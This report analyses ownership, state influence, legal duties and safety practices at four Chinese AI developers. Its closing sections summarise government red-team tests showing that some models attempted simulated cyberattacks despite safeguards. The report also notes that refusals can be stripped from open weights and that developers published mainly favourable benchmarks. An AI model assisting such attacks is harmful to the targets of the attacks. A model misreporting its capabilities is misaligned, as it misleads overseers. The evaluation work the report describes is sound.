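On 30 April 2021, Beijing ByteDance Technology sold a 1% stake to WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology. The buyer was owned by a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator), the state broadcaster China Media Group, and the Beijing city government's investment arm, according to BusinessLive's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). The deal let the buyer appoint one of Beijing ByteDance Technology's three directors, and the buyer chose Wu Shugang, whom SCMP described as a government official.

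The state paid only 2 million yuan (about $309,000) for its stake in a ByteDance unit, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The unit was raising its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan at the time, so the state paid one yuan for each yuan of capital it received. By comparison, Tencent paid about 30,400 yuan for each yuan of DeepSeek's capital in November 2026.

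The Beijing company held some of the ByteDance group's licences and, like MiniMax's licensed company, may have been worth little by itself, so ByteDance didn't necessarily give away something valuable. The board seat probably mattered far more to the state than any profit from the shares.

The stake also covered only part of ByteDance. The company told Reuters that the subsidiary related to some of its video and information platforms in China (Euronews, 2021). These included Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the news app Jinri Toutiao, according to SCMP. The deal gave the state no stake in TikTok. A source told BusinessLive that ByteDance had negotiated for the government to invest in the Beijing company instead of the holding company that included the overseas businesses.

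Wu's exact powers are less certain. A director can read the board's papers and argue against a plan, but two directors can normally outvote a third unless the articles or a contract require the third's consent. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Financial Times report that Wu has a say over business strategy, which could mean a veto or just a vote. Even without a veto, the other directors would have had good reason to listen to Wu, who represented a group that included the internet regulator's fund.

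The China Project also cites a Reuters report that the two sides agreed on the stake in late 2019, although the stake did not appear on the register until 2021. An outsider checking the register in 2020 would have missed it, and one checking today could miss a similar agreement.

### Does any of the four have a golden share?

ByteDance's golden share was in a subsidiary with licences. At MiniMax, a similar share would most likely be in one of the two companies that hold the licences for its apps and websites. Yan and one employee own both companies, so neither has a state shareholder. At the listed parent, all shareholders' special rights ended when its shares began trading.

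Zhipu's state-linked investors also gave up their special rights before its shares began trading, but only the rights attached to shares in Zhipu itself. The company has subsidiaries in many cities, and a state body could hold a small stake with special rights in one of them. That would give it a say in the subsidiary's decisions but no extra votes in the parent company, which raises the money and whose shareholders elect the board.

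Moonshot's shareholder terms are still not public. Its move onshore changes who owns the mainland company, so a state body could become a shareholder along with the existing investors.

The state could also influence a developer through its investors. For example, Sayari describes the internet regulator's use of a golden share in an Alibaba subsidiary. But that share wouldn't let the regulator decide how Alibaba votes its stakes in MiniMax or Moonshot, unless the subsidiary owned those stakes.

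Officials could still ask any of the four for a golden share. They would have some bargaining power over DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both need regulators' clearance to list. Moonshot has already agreed to dismantle its offshore structure under similar pressure. The ByteDance stake covered platforms that select what the public reads and watches. If the internet regulator wanted the same kind of access to an AI developer, it would be more likely to target a company with a popular chatbot than one that mainly sells models to businesses.

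### The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek

Techmeme's *Sources* summarises a Bloomberg report that the national AI fund got votes in DeepSeek while investors such as Tencent and JD.com did not. The Information had already reported the same arrangement, though both outlets may have spoken to the same people. But an ordinary shareholder normally gets one vote per share.

The ByteDance and DeepSeek stakes differ in almost every other way:

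| | State stake in Beijing ByteDance | National AI fund in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | 1% | about 0.4% |
| Price per yuan of registered capital | 1 yuan | about 21,000 yuan in the first round |
| Board seat | one of three | none reported |
| State bodies involved | internet regulator's fund, state broadcaster, Beijing city government | mainly the Big Fund, whose largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance |

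The fund paid about the same price as Tencent and the other commercial investors in the first round. This suggests it was making an ordinary investment, although an investor can pay full price and still negotiate special rights.

A board seat for the fund would probably be fairly easy to find, because the public register lists a company's directors. Wu's name at ByteDance became public that way. 敖 used registration data to report that the fund had become a shareholder in DeepSeek, and mentioned no new director or special rights. A private contract could still give the fund a veto, but DeepSeek would have to disclose that veto in the prospectus for its planned Shanghai listing.

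## What duties do the companies and the people who control them carry?

The people who run the four developers owe duties of loyalty and care to their companies, and Chinese law extends these duties to a founder who runs a company without sitting on its board. Investors would often struggle to enforce them, especially at DeepSeek, where Liang Wenfeng's companies manage nearly all the shareholders that could sue him. The state has stronger means of enforcing the duties owed to it, because regulators can suspend a chatbot and officials can stop the people who develop it from leaving the country.

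None of the four companies has published a charter that commits it to safety. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax have made voluntary safety promises, but outsiders have no obvious way to enforce them.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and diligence | Directors, senior executives, and controllers who run the company | The company | The company or its shareholders, in court |
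| Not ordering harmful acts | Controlling shareholders and actual controllers | The company and its shareholders | The company or its shareholders, in court |
| Managing a partnership properly | The general partner | The partnership and its partners | The partners, in court or arbitration |
| Social responsibility | Mainland companies | Staff, consumers and the public | Nobody directly |
| Chatbot registration and content control | Companies offering AI to the public in mainland China | The state and users | The internet regulator and other agencies |
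| Assisting police and intelligence work | Organisations and citizens | The state | Police and security agencies |
| Getting permission to travel abroad | Some senior AI staff and relatives, reportedly | The state | Officials and employers |
| Voluntary safety promises | The companies that signed | The public | Nobody |

### Loyalty and diligence

The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* gives directors, supervisors (who monitor the board) and senior executives general duties of loyalty and diligence. Loyalty means avoiding conflicts between their own interests and the company's, and not using their powers for improper gain. Diligence means acting in the company's best interests with the reasonable care of an ordinary manager. The previous law named both duties without explaining them, according to *Company Law*, a guide by the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun.

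More specific rules cover common conflicts of interest. A director who wants to do business with the company must report the deal and get approval from the board or the shareholders, whichever the company's articles require. Similar rules apply to a director who wants to take an opportunity that belongs to the company or run a business like the company's. Any income a director earns by breaking these rules belongs to the company.

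Under Article 180, a controlling shareholder or actual controller who isn't a director but runs the company's affairs owes the same two duties. Under Article 192, if a controlling shareholder or actual controller instructs a director or senior executive to harm the company or its shareholders, both are liable for the whole loss. For example, if a director sells equipment too cheaply on a controlling founder's orders and the company loses 100 million yuan, the company can claim the full amount from either of them.

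Under these articles, founders can owe duties even if they stay off the board. Yan Junjie at MiniMax and Liu Debing at Zhipu are directors, so they owe duties anyway. The Decoder describes Liang as DeepSeek's chief executive, which would make him a senior executive. Even without that title, he would owe both duties as long as he runs DeepSeek in practice.

The duties still leave a founder a lot of freedom. Liang's plan to put smarter models ahead of quick profits probably doesn't breach them, because a company's best interests can be long-term. A deal that enriched his hedge fund, High-Flyer, at DeepSeek's expense would be much harder to defend.

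### Could anyone at DeepSeek stop such a deal?

If DeepSeek planned to sell computing time to High-Flyer at well below cost, directors with an interest in High-Flyer could not vote on the deal. If fewer than three other directors attended the board meeting, the decision would go to the shareholders. The Company Law doesn't bar interested shareholders from voting on an ordinary deal of this kind, so Liang could approve it with the 99.6% of votes he directs. He could still face a claim, because Article 22 makes controllers pay for losses they cause through related-party deals.

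The law is stricter about guarantees. If DeepSeek wanted to guarantee Liang's personal debts, neither he nor any shareholder he controls could vote on the guarantee, so the national AI fund would decide alone with its 0.39% stake. This is a rare exception to Liang's control of shareholder votes.

If a harmful deal went ahead, a shareholder would first have to ask DeepSeek's supervisors in writing to sue the directors responsible. If the supervisors refused or did nothing for 30 days, the shareholder could sue on the company's behalf. The national AI fund is the only shareholder outside Liang's group, so it is the only one likely to sue him.

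The fund would have little financial reason to sue. Any damages would go to DeepSeek, so a successful claim for 1 billion yuan would add only about 4 million yuan to the value of the fund's stake. A lawsuit this large could easily cost more than that. The fund's government backers might still want it to sue for policy reasons.

### What does a general partner owe its investors?

Tencent and the other investors in DeepSeek's partnerships have separate rights against Hangzhou Chengce, the general partner that Liang owns. Under China's Partnership Enterprise Law, a general partner may not harm the partnership. It needs the other partners' consent to trade with the partnership, unless the partnership agreement says otherwise, and it must report regularly on the partnership's business and finances.

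A general partner is also liable for all the partnership's debts. But Chengce is a limited company, so creditors could normally take only Chengce's assets, not Liang's personal wealth.

Liang's two roles could easily conflict. Suppose DeepSeek issued him new registered capital equal to a tenth of the existing total, at a tenth of the November 2026 price. He would pay about 6 billion yuan for capital worth about 60 billion at the November price. The investors in Hangzhou Chengyan, the larger of the two investment partnerships, would lose about 8.5 billion yuan in value, or 8% of what they paid. Chengyan would normally have the right to buy part of the new capital, but Chengce decides whether to use that right.

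Limited partners can sue a general partner that harms their interests. If the general partner doesn't enforce the partnership's rights, they can also sue in their own names on the partnership's behalf. Tencent could therefore sue Chengce over the cheap share issue. It might also sue Liang on Chengyan's behalf, because shareholders who abuse their rights must compensate other shareholders. That would be harder, because Tencent would have to enforce Chengyan's right against a shareholder in a different company.

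The national AI fund could make its claim against Liang directly. In a limited liability company, it could also ask DeepSeek to buy its shares at a reasonable price if a controlling shareholder's abuse had seriously harmed it. The partnership agreements may require Tencent and the others to take their disputes to private arbitration, in which case the public might never hear about them.

### Zhipu's directors and MiniMax's

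Zhipu is a mainland company, so the Company Law governs its directors' duties. Shareholders can sue a director on the company's behalf only if they have held at least 1% of its shares for 180 days in a row. They can combine their shares to reach 1%, but that stake was worth about HK$7.4 billion at the price of the July 2026 share sale, so small investors would need many others to join them.

The waiting period also delays claims by newer investors. Zhipu's H shares began trading in January 2026, so nobody who bought them on the exchange could meet the 180-day requirement before July. Inspecting the accounting books requires a 3% stake held for the same period, according to Mondaq. A shareholder who sues over a personal loss, rather than the company's, doesn't need a minimum stake.

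A Shanghai listing would give small investors more help, because China's Securities Law allows an official investor protection body to sue on a listed company's behalf, however few shares it owns and however recently it bought them. If DeepSeek listed in Shanghai, the national AI fund would no longer be the only likely claimant.

MiniMax is a Cayman company, so its directors' duties are governed by Cayman law, which largely follows English case law. The directors must act in good faith for the company, use their powers for proper purposes, avoid conflicts of interest and take reasonable care. Zhipu's directors owe similar duties, but the way to enforce them in court is different.

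Normally only MiniMax itself could sue a director for harming it. A Cayman court can make an exception when the people responsible control the company and prevent it from suing. Yan casts 69% of the votes on most matters, so a claim against him could fit this exception. An investor wouldn't need to hold 1% of the shares, but would have to persuade the court to let the case continue.

Under Chinese company law, Zhipu's larger shareholders can sue on behalf of a wholly owned subsidiary if a director harms it. The same law governs MiniMax's mainland subsidiaries and their directors, but it doesn't give MiniMax's investors this right, because they own shares in a Cayman company and the right covers shareholders of mainland companies.

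Hong Kong's regulators can act against the directors of both companies. The stock exchange requires all of them to meet at least the standard of care in Hong Kong law, and it can criticise them publicly. The Securities and Futures Commission can ask a court to ban a director for up to 15 years, or to order the company to sue. Regulatory action is probably more useful to a small investor than a private lawsuit, though collecting money from someone whose assets are on the mainland could be difficult.

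### Is there a duty to develop AI safely?

Some American AI companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Chinese company law has no equivalent form.

A mainland developer could still put a safety commitment in its articles of association, which bind the company, its shareholders and its directors. A director who broke the commitment and caused the company a loss would have to compensate it. But shareholders could remove the clause with two-thirds of the votes, which Liang has at DeepSeek. Members of the public could not sue under the articles.

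Article 20 of the Company Law comes closest to a general public duty. It requires companies to fully consider the interests of employees, consumers and other stakeholders, as well as the environment and other public interests, and to "assume social responsibilities". It encourages but does not require companies to take part in public welfare work and publish social responsibility reports.

Article 20 doesn't define how much consideration is enough, who can sue or what a company must pay. Courts have sometimes cited an earlier version to support decisions based on more specific rules, but it is a weak basis for a claim by itself. It may be more useful as a defence. If shareholders complained that a company had delayed a profitable model for safety tests, its directors could cite the article to justify considering the public.

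People outside the company have a better chance under other laws. Suppose a developer released a model after its own tests showed that the model could help hackers. A hospital that lost money in an attack could sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to prove that the model contributed to the attack. Under Article 191, directors are also personally liable to outsiders if they cause harm deliberately or through gross negligence in their work. Test results that the board had seen and ignored could be important evidence.

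### Getting a chatbot approved

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not internal research or services available only abroad. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials use this process to test chatbots before launch, so registration works much like a licence. Zhipu and MiniMax were among the first companies to complete it, at the end of August 2023.

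A technical document from February 2024 describes the tests. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and invasion of privacy. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

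Most of these risks concern what a chatbot writes. A model could pass and still be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping a skilled user carry out a cyberattack.

A provider is legally responsible for the content its service produces. If it finds illegal content, the provider must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Regulators can also demand to know where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, which most of DeepSeek's investors have no right to see. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

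Rules for particular products can add to these duties. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled custom AI agents in 2026 ahead of new rules on human-like AI, according to a headline in China Law & Practice. Of the four developers, MiniMax probably has the most to lose from such rules, because it runs Xingye, an app for talking to AI characters.

The Cybersecurity Law has mentioned AI explicitly since an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules and safety supervision. It sets goals for the government rather than detailed new duties for developers, but regulators can use it to justify further rules.

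The amendment also raised the maximum fines in the most serious cases to 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for a person directly responsible. Ten million yuan is about 0.01% of what DeepSeek raised in its second funding round. Suspension of its service would be a far greater threat to a developer with this much money than a fine.

In September 2026 China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. If they did, the companies may have sent personal data abroad without meeting the legal conditions. The report didn't establish that either company had broken the law.

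### Must a developer help the intelligence services?

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to law", and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. The law applies to founder-owned and state-owned companies alike, so it covers all four developers' mainland companies and their Chinese staff.

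In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an influential broad reading of the law, Tanner (2017) argued that it moved companies' obligations from helping to catch spies towards helping China gather intelligence. The law doesn't define intelligence work and ties it to a concept of national security that covers almost any subject. It also allows officials to punish people who "obstruct" intelligence work, without specifying whether simply refusing to help counts as obstruction. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) also warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to assist its intelligence services.

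The narrow reading relies on the words "according to law" and on the rest of the statute. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to make people actively gather information, and that the law has no penalty for simply declining to help. Under Article 11, agencies should collect intelligence about foreign-linked activities that harm China's security or interests. The Chinese scholar Gu Bin has argued that the law covers defensive work and doesn't authorise pre-emptive spying.

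The telecoms company Huawei had a commercial interest in the narrow reading. It gave American regulators a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, the firm that wrote the guide to directors' duties, and later told Britain's parliament that the London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed the opinion. The Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* reports that Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but said it wasn't authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned Zhong Lun's independence because the firm's managing partner was a deputy Party secretary.

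A May 2017 draft listed companies among those that had to help, but the final law refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner took the change as a sign that the drafters had softened the text, though he doubted that businesses would benefit much. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson 2025), a Swedish policy brief, concludes instead that the drafters chose the general word to cover organisations of every kind. Carlsson's reading is more convincing on this point, since a company is plainly an organisation.

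Both readings may overstate the statute's importance. Carlsson argues that the Party-state's power over people in China already made it hard for them to refuse the security services before 2017. The legal scholar Donald Clarke made a similar objection to Zhong Lun's opinion in remarks reposted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, arguing that officials can put many kinds of pressure on a company without prosecuting anyone. Even Daum accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

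Other laws make the duty more specific for a company that holds user data. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law requires organisations to hand over data that these agencies need for national security or criminal investigations, once the agencies have completed an approval procedure. The fine for refusing is between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. A large developer could easily pay that, but it has a much stronger reason to comply because it risks losing its licence or its regulators' goodwill.

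A company also has few ways to challenge a demand. Cory (2026) told a US congressional commission that China has no independent courts that can review the state's access to data, and that companies don't have to disclose that access. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that officials rarely make such demands.

DeepSeek tells users worldwide that it processes and stores their personal data in China, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Chinese officials could therefore ask the company for foreign users' chats as well as domestic users'. People who run a downloaded DeepSeek model on their own computers avoid this problem because their questions never reach the company.

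In June 2025 an anonymous US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and shared user information with its surveillance agencies, according to OODA Loop. That would go beyond what the law requires, but the official didn't publish evidence. In February 2025 China's foreign ministry had said it never requires companies to collect or store data illegally (Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025)). That statement doesn't rule out requests that are legal in China, which are the ones in dispute.

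### Who holds the passports?

In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of important DeepSeek research staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were also screening potential investors before letting them meet its managers.

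Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that wider restrictions required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get government approval to travel abroad, according to FeedBagel's summary, *China Expands Overseas Travel Restrictions to AI Professionals at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* added that employers were asking staff for their passports, sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance.

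In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to travel, according to InternetUA. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) reports that the rules apply to some start-up founders and even to short private trips. All of these accounts rely on anonymous sources cited by two news organisations, but the two reported similar measures more than a year apart. Some restriction on DeepSeek's staff is therefore likely, though the number of people affected is uncertain.

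A new State Council regulation explicitly allows the commerce ministry and other central agencies to bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The State Council published it on 22 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* points out that these bans have no fixed time limit, whereas bans for some other offences last between six months and three years.

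The regulation doesn't explain the restrictions at DeepSeek, which began earlier and reportedly cover people who haven't broken any rule. Song and Guan, lawyers at Han Kun, conclude that officials can't use the new power against someone just because of their job or employer. An older law lets central agencies stop citizens whose departure might endanger national security, but that is different from letting an employer collect its staff's passports. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport illegally, so a company would need either legal authority or an employee's genuine consent.

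The new power could still affect a researcher who leaves for a foreign competitor. If the researcher took unreleased training methods that needed an export licence, officials could treat this as a technology trade violation and impose a ban on the researcher's next visit to China. By 6 November 2026, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that follows export controls, had found neither detailed rules for using the power nor a reported case.

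### Safety promises

Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. MiniMax joined later, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. The signatories promised to decide what level of risk from their most advanced models would be intolerable, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. They also agreed that by a summit in Paris in February 2025 they would publish their plans for doing this.

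Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax published such a plan by the deadline. Under the commitments, there is no penalty and nobody is responsible for checking compliance, so a company that breaks them mainly risks bad publicity.

DeepSeek made similar promises at home in December 2024, when it and 16 other companies signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. These include testing models before release, protecting data and setting up teams to manage safety risks. The alliance's close links to the industry ministry give its members a reason to cooperate. However, signing didn't give users or investors a right to sue.

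A promise can gain legal force if a company repeats it in a prospectus or contract. For example, investors could sue a company that falsely stated in a Hong Kong prospectus that it tests every model for dangerous abilities. Business customers can write the same promise into a contract and seek damages if the developer breaks it.

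## Does ownership change how the developers behave?

There is little evidence so far that ownership changes how the developers behave, except perhaps in how they earn money. Two months after listing, MiniMax launched a model without publishing its weights, though it later published them. DeepSeek raised its prices, hired more people and began charging for more services after it took outside money in June 2026. But it was planning for revenue before the money arrived, and it still publishes weights. On safety and censorship, developers with very different owners seem to behave much alike, probably because they face the same laws, chip shortages and competitors.

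### A sample of four

If ownership strongly affected behavior, the four companies should differ in predictable ways. Zhipu and MiniMax have public shareholders who care about revenue, so they might release less for free. State-linked investors own about 17% of Zhipu, so it might censor more or switch to Chinese chips sooner. Liang Wenfeng has nearly all the votes at DeepSeek, so he could put off making money for longer than the others.

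With only four companies, behaviour can easily line up with ownership by chance. Suppose each company, whoever owns it, has an even chance of tightening its licences. In two of the 16 equally likely outcomes, both listed companies do one thing and both unlisted companies do the other, so the chance of such a split is one in eight. Across five unrelated kinds of behaviour, the chance of at least one such split is about 49%. Regrouping the companies by state money or founders' voting power gives more chances to find one.

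The companies also differ in ways that have little to do with their owners. MiniMax runs consumer apps, for example, while Zhipu earned most of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' computers. Comparing a company with itself before and after its ownership changed avoids this problem, but only eleven months have passed since the two listings, and under six since DeepSeek's first round. Rivals, chip prices and the models also changed in those months.

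### Did Zhipu and MiniMax close their models after listing?

Published weights let cloud companies sell access to a model, often without paying its developer. Public shareholders might object to that.

About five weeks after its January listing, MiniMax still licensed the trained weights of its M2.5 model (MiniMax, 2026). On 18 March it launched M2.7 with closed weights. In *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026), CIW called M2.7 the company's first proprietary model and wrote that MiniMax was following Zhipu's lead.

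MiniMax later published the M2.7 weights, but under a non-commercial licence that requires businesses to get written permission. A MiniMax representative said on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the company was trying to balance open-source values with "business sustainability". Users complained, and MiniMax eased the terms for its M3 model, according to a company post relayed in PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*.

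The timing fits the idea that listing made MiniMax more protective of its revenue. No shareholder could have forced the decision on Yan Junjie, who has 69% of the votes, but he had reason to care about the share price if he wanted the company to sell more shares, as it did in July. But MiniMax's shares had risen roughly 475% since the listing, according to CIW, so investors had little reason to press for a change. The company also reversed part of the policy without any change in its controlling shareholder or its listing.

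Zhipu's record is even harder to explain by its stock market listing. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 came with an MIT licence, which lets businesses use the model freely. Moonshot is unlisted, yet it attached a commercial condition to its Kimi K2.5 model. Companies with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name prominently, according to BestHub, a blog for software developers.

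Some restrictions come from the law. MiniMax has temporarily limited the open weights of its H3 model in certain regions, citing copyright, content safety and unclear regulation. Organisations there can still apply for a licence.

### DeepSeek's prices before and after June 2026

DeepSeek is a better test because it went from having no outside investors to having dozens. At first sight, its prices rose sharply. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) described the August increase as a break from China's long price war.

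The next table shows prices for DeepSeek's V4-Pro model in yuan per million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. "Cached" input is text that DeepSeek has already processed for an earlier request.

| | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Launch price, April | 0.1 | about 12 | 24 |
| After a 75% cut, made permanent in May | 0.025 | about 3 | 6 |
| Peak hours from 16 August | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |
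| Off-peak hours from 16 August | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The April and May prices come mainly from Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* (2026). For new input, the table converts the $1.74 recorded by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) when it evaluated the model. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives the August peak prices, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists off-peak rates at half those prices.

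The 1,100% increase applies only to cached input at peak times. The price of output at peak times rose 350%, from an unusually low base. Compared with launch prices, output became 12.5% more expensive at peak times and 44% cheaper at other times, while uncached input became cheaper all day. DeepSeek had mostly withdrawn a discount that it had confirmed about three weeks before its first funding round closed.

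DeepSeek then cut some prices again. V4.1 Flash, a smaller model released on 10 September, costs 4 yuan per million output tokens off-peak and 8 yuan at peak. It scored higher than V4-Pro on all of DeepSeek's measures, according to the blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*, so DeepSeek began sending V4-Pro requests to it. A V4-Pro customer who had paid 6 yuan in early June was now paying roughly the same for a better model. Prices rose for customers of the cheaper V4-Flash, which had cost $0.28 before August, according to Fortune (2026), while its successor cost $0.60 or $1.20 depending on the hour.

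By early August, Zhipu had also raised prices three times in 2026 and Tencent's cloud business twice, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*, which attributed the increases to cost pressure across the industry. It is therefore hard to conclude that DeepSeek's investors caused its increase.

### What else changed at DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's hiring plans grew as soon as its first funding round closed. *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* (Hale, 2026) reported in late June that the company wanted to at least double every department and was looking for product managers as well as engineers. The money from the round must have helped with this expansion. In October DeepSeek was still expanding quickly while it presented growth plans to investors, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new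 growth plans* (2026).

DeepSeek also built more products. According to Huxiu's *压力给到梁文锋一边了* (2026), 1.54 million people used Harness, DeepSeek's tool for running AI agents, through the company's own service on 4 November. They used about 92 trillion tokens that day, or roughly 60 million each. On 13 November DeepSeek opened a set of services for software developers, with separate charges for web search, text recognition and speech. By 19 November, nearly seven months after V4 first appeared, it had not released a new flagship model.

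The sale of speech and file-reading services is probably the strongest evidence of a change in priorities. It fits poorly with Liang's reported plan in May to work only on making models more intelligent, though agents need such tools to carry out harder tasks.

But the investors may not have caused the change. They have almost no votes, and The Information reported on 8 May, more than a month before the round closed, that DeepSeek was already planning ways to earn revenue. The Information later reported that DeepSeek raised the money because it was alarmed by Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's progress may also have led DeepSeek to look for more income.

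Demand was also growing before the price rise. By mid-July DeepSeek's revenue was running at $400 million or more a year. That is at least $33 million a month, nearly half of the $70.7 million it earned in the first seven months of 2026. By September the annual rate had reached $1 billion, helped by the higher prices, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Liang's plans for a Shanghai listing give him another reason to increase revenue, and he controls that decision.

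DeepSeek's openness changed much less. It published the weights of V4-Pro in April, before it had investors, and those of an updated V4-Flash after its first funding round. When an updated V4-Pro appeared on 12 August, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, could not confirm whether DeepSeek would publish its weights. But V4.1 Flash, which began handling requests to V4-Pro a month later, has open weights, according to CometAPI, which resells access to models.

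### Who scores better on safety?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The index covers DeepSeek, Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai) and Alibaba Cloud, but not Moonshot or MiniMax. Alibaba Cloud is a useful comparison because it belongs to a large listed internet company.

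| Area | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | D- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | F | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D- |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D |
| **Overall score (maximum 4.3)** | **0.88 (D-)** | **0.47 (F)** | **0.87 (D-)** |

Anthropic came first with 2.66. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud scored almost the same despite having very different owners, and DeepSeek scored well below both. The evidence is mixed on whether listed companies did better because they are used to disclosure. Zhipu answered the institute's survey and DeepSeek didn't, but Alibaba Cloud didn't answer it either. Zhipu's grade also fell from a D in the previous edition, before it listed, to a D- afterwards.

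The index doesn't measure the effect of DeepSeek's investors, because the experts used evidence only up to 3 June, about two weeks before the first funding round closed. It is also partly circular as a test of whether ownership affects behavior, since one of its 37 indicators is the company's legal structure. The institute gave all three Chinese companies nearly identical advice, which included publishing a full safety framework. It attributed their ratings largely to China's regulations rather than to independent leadership on safety.

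### Government tests and the companies' own claims

CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. Zhipu also rated its model more highly than CAISI did. It described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored 42% on a private test of moving software between programming languages, compared with 44% for V4-Pro and 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

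CAISI is an American agency judging America's competitors, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion too. But it chose the tests for V4-Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced some of the scores that each company had published. Both companies' scores seem to be real, but they reported tests on which their models did well. Being listed on the stock market apparently didn't make Zhipu more cautious about this than DeepSeek.

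Zhipu published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI measured these itself. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

Moonshot's K3 had a similar weakness. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by the British and American institutes (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Zhipu had signed the Seoul safety commitments and Moonshot hadn't, but neither model's safeguards prevented this kind of misuse. Anyone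 who downloads the weights can also remove the refusals.

Less evidence is available for the other two, DeepSeek and MiniMax. CAISI's report on DeepSeek's V4-Pro gives no results for safeguards, and CAISI does not seem to have published an evaluation of any MiniMax model. The absence of a report may reflect decisions in Washington more than the developer's behavior. A former State Department official recalled in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months.

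Zhipu and Moonshot both became more careful later in 2026. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security firms and other partners tested the model in the meantime, and this time Zhipu published its hacking scores. In October, Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

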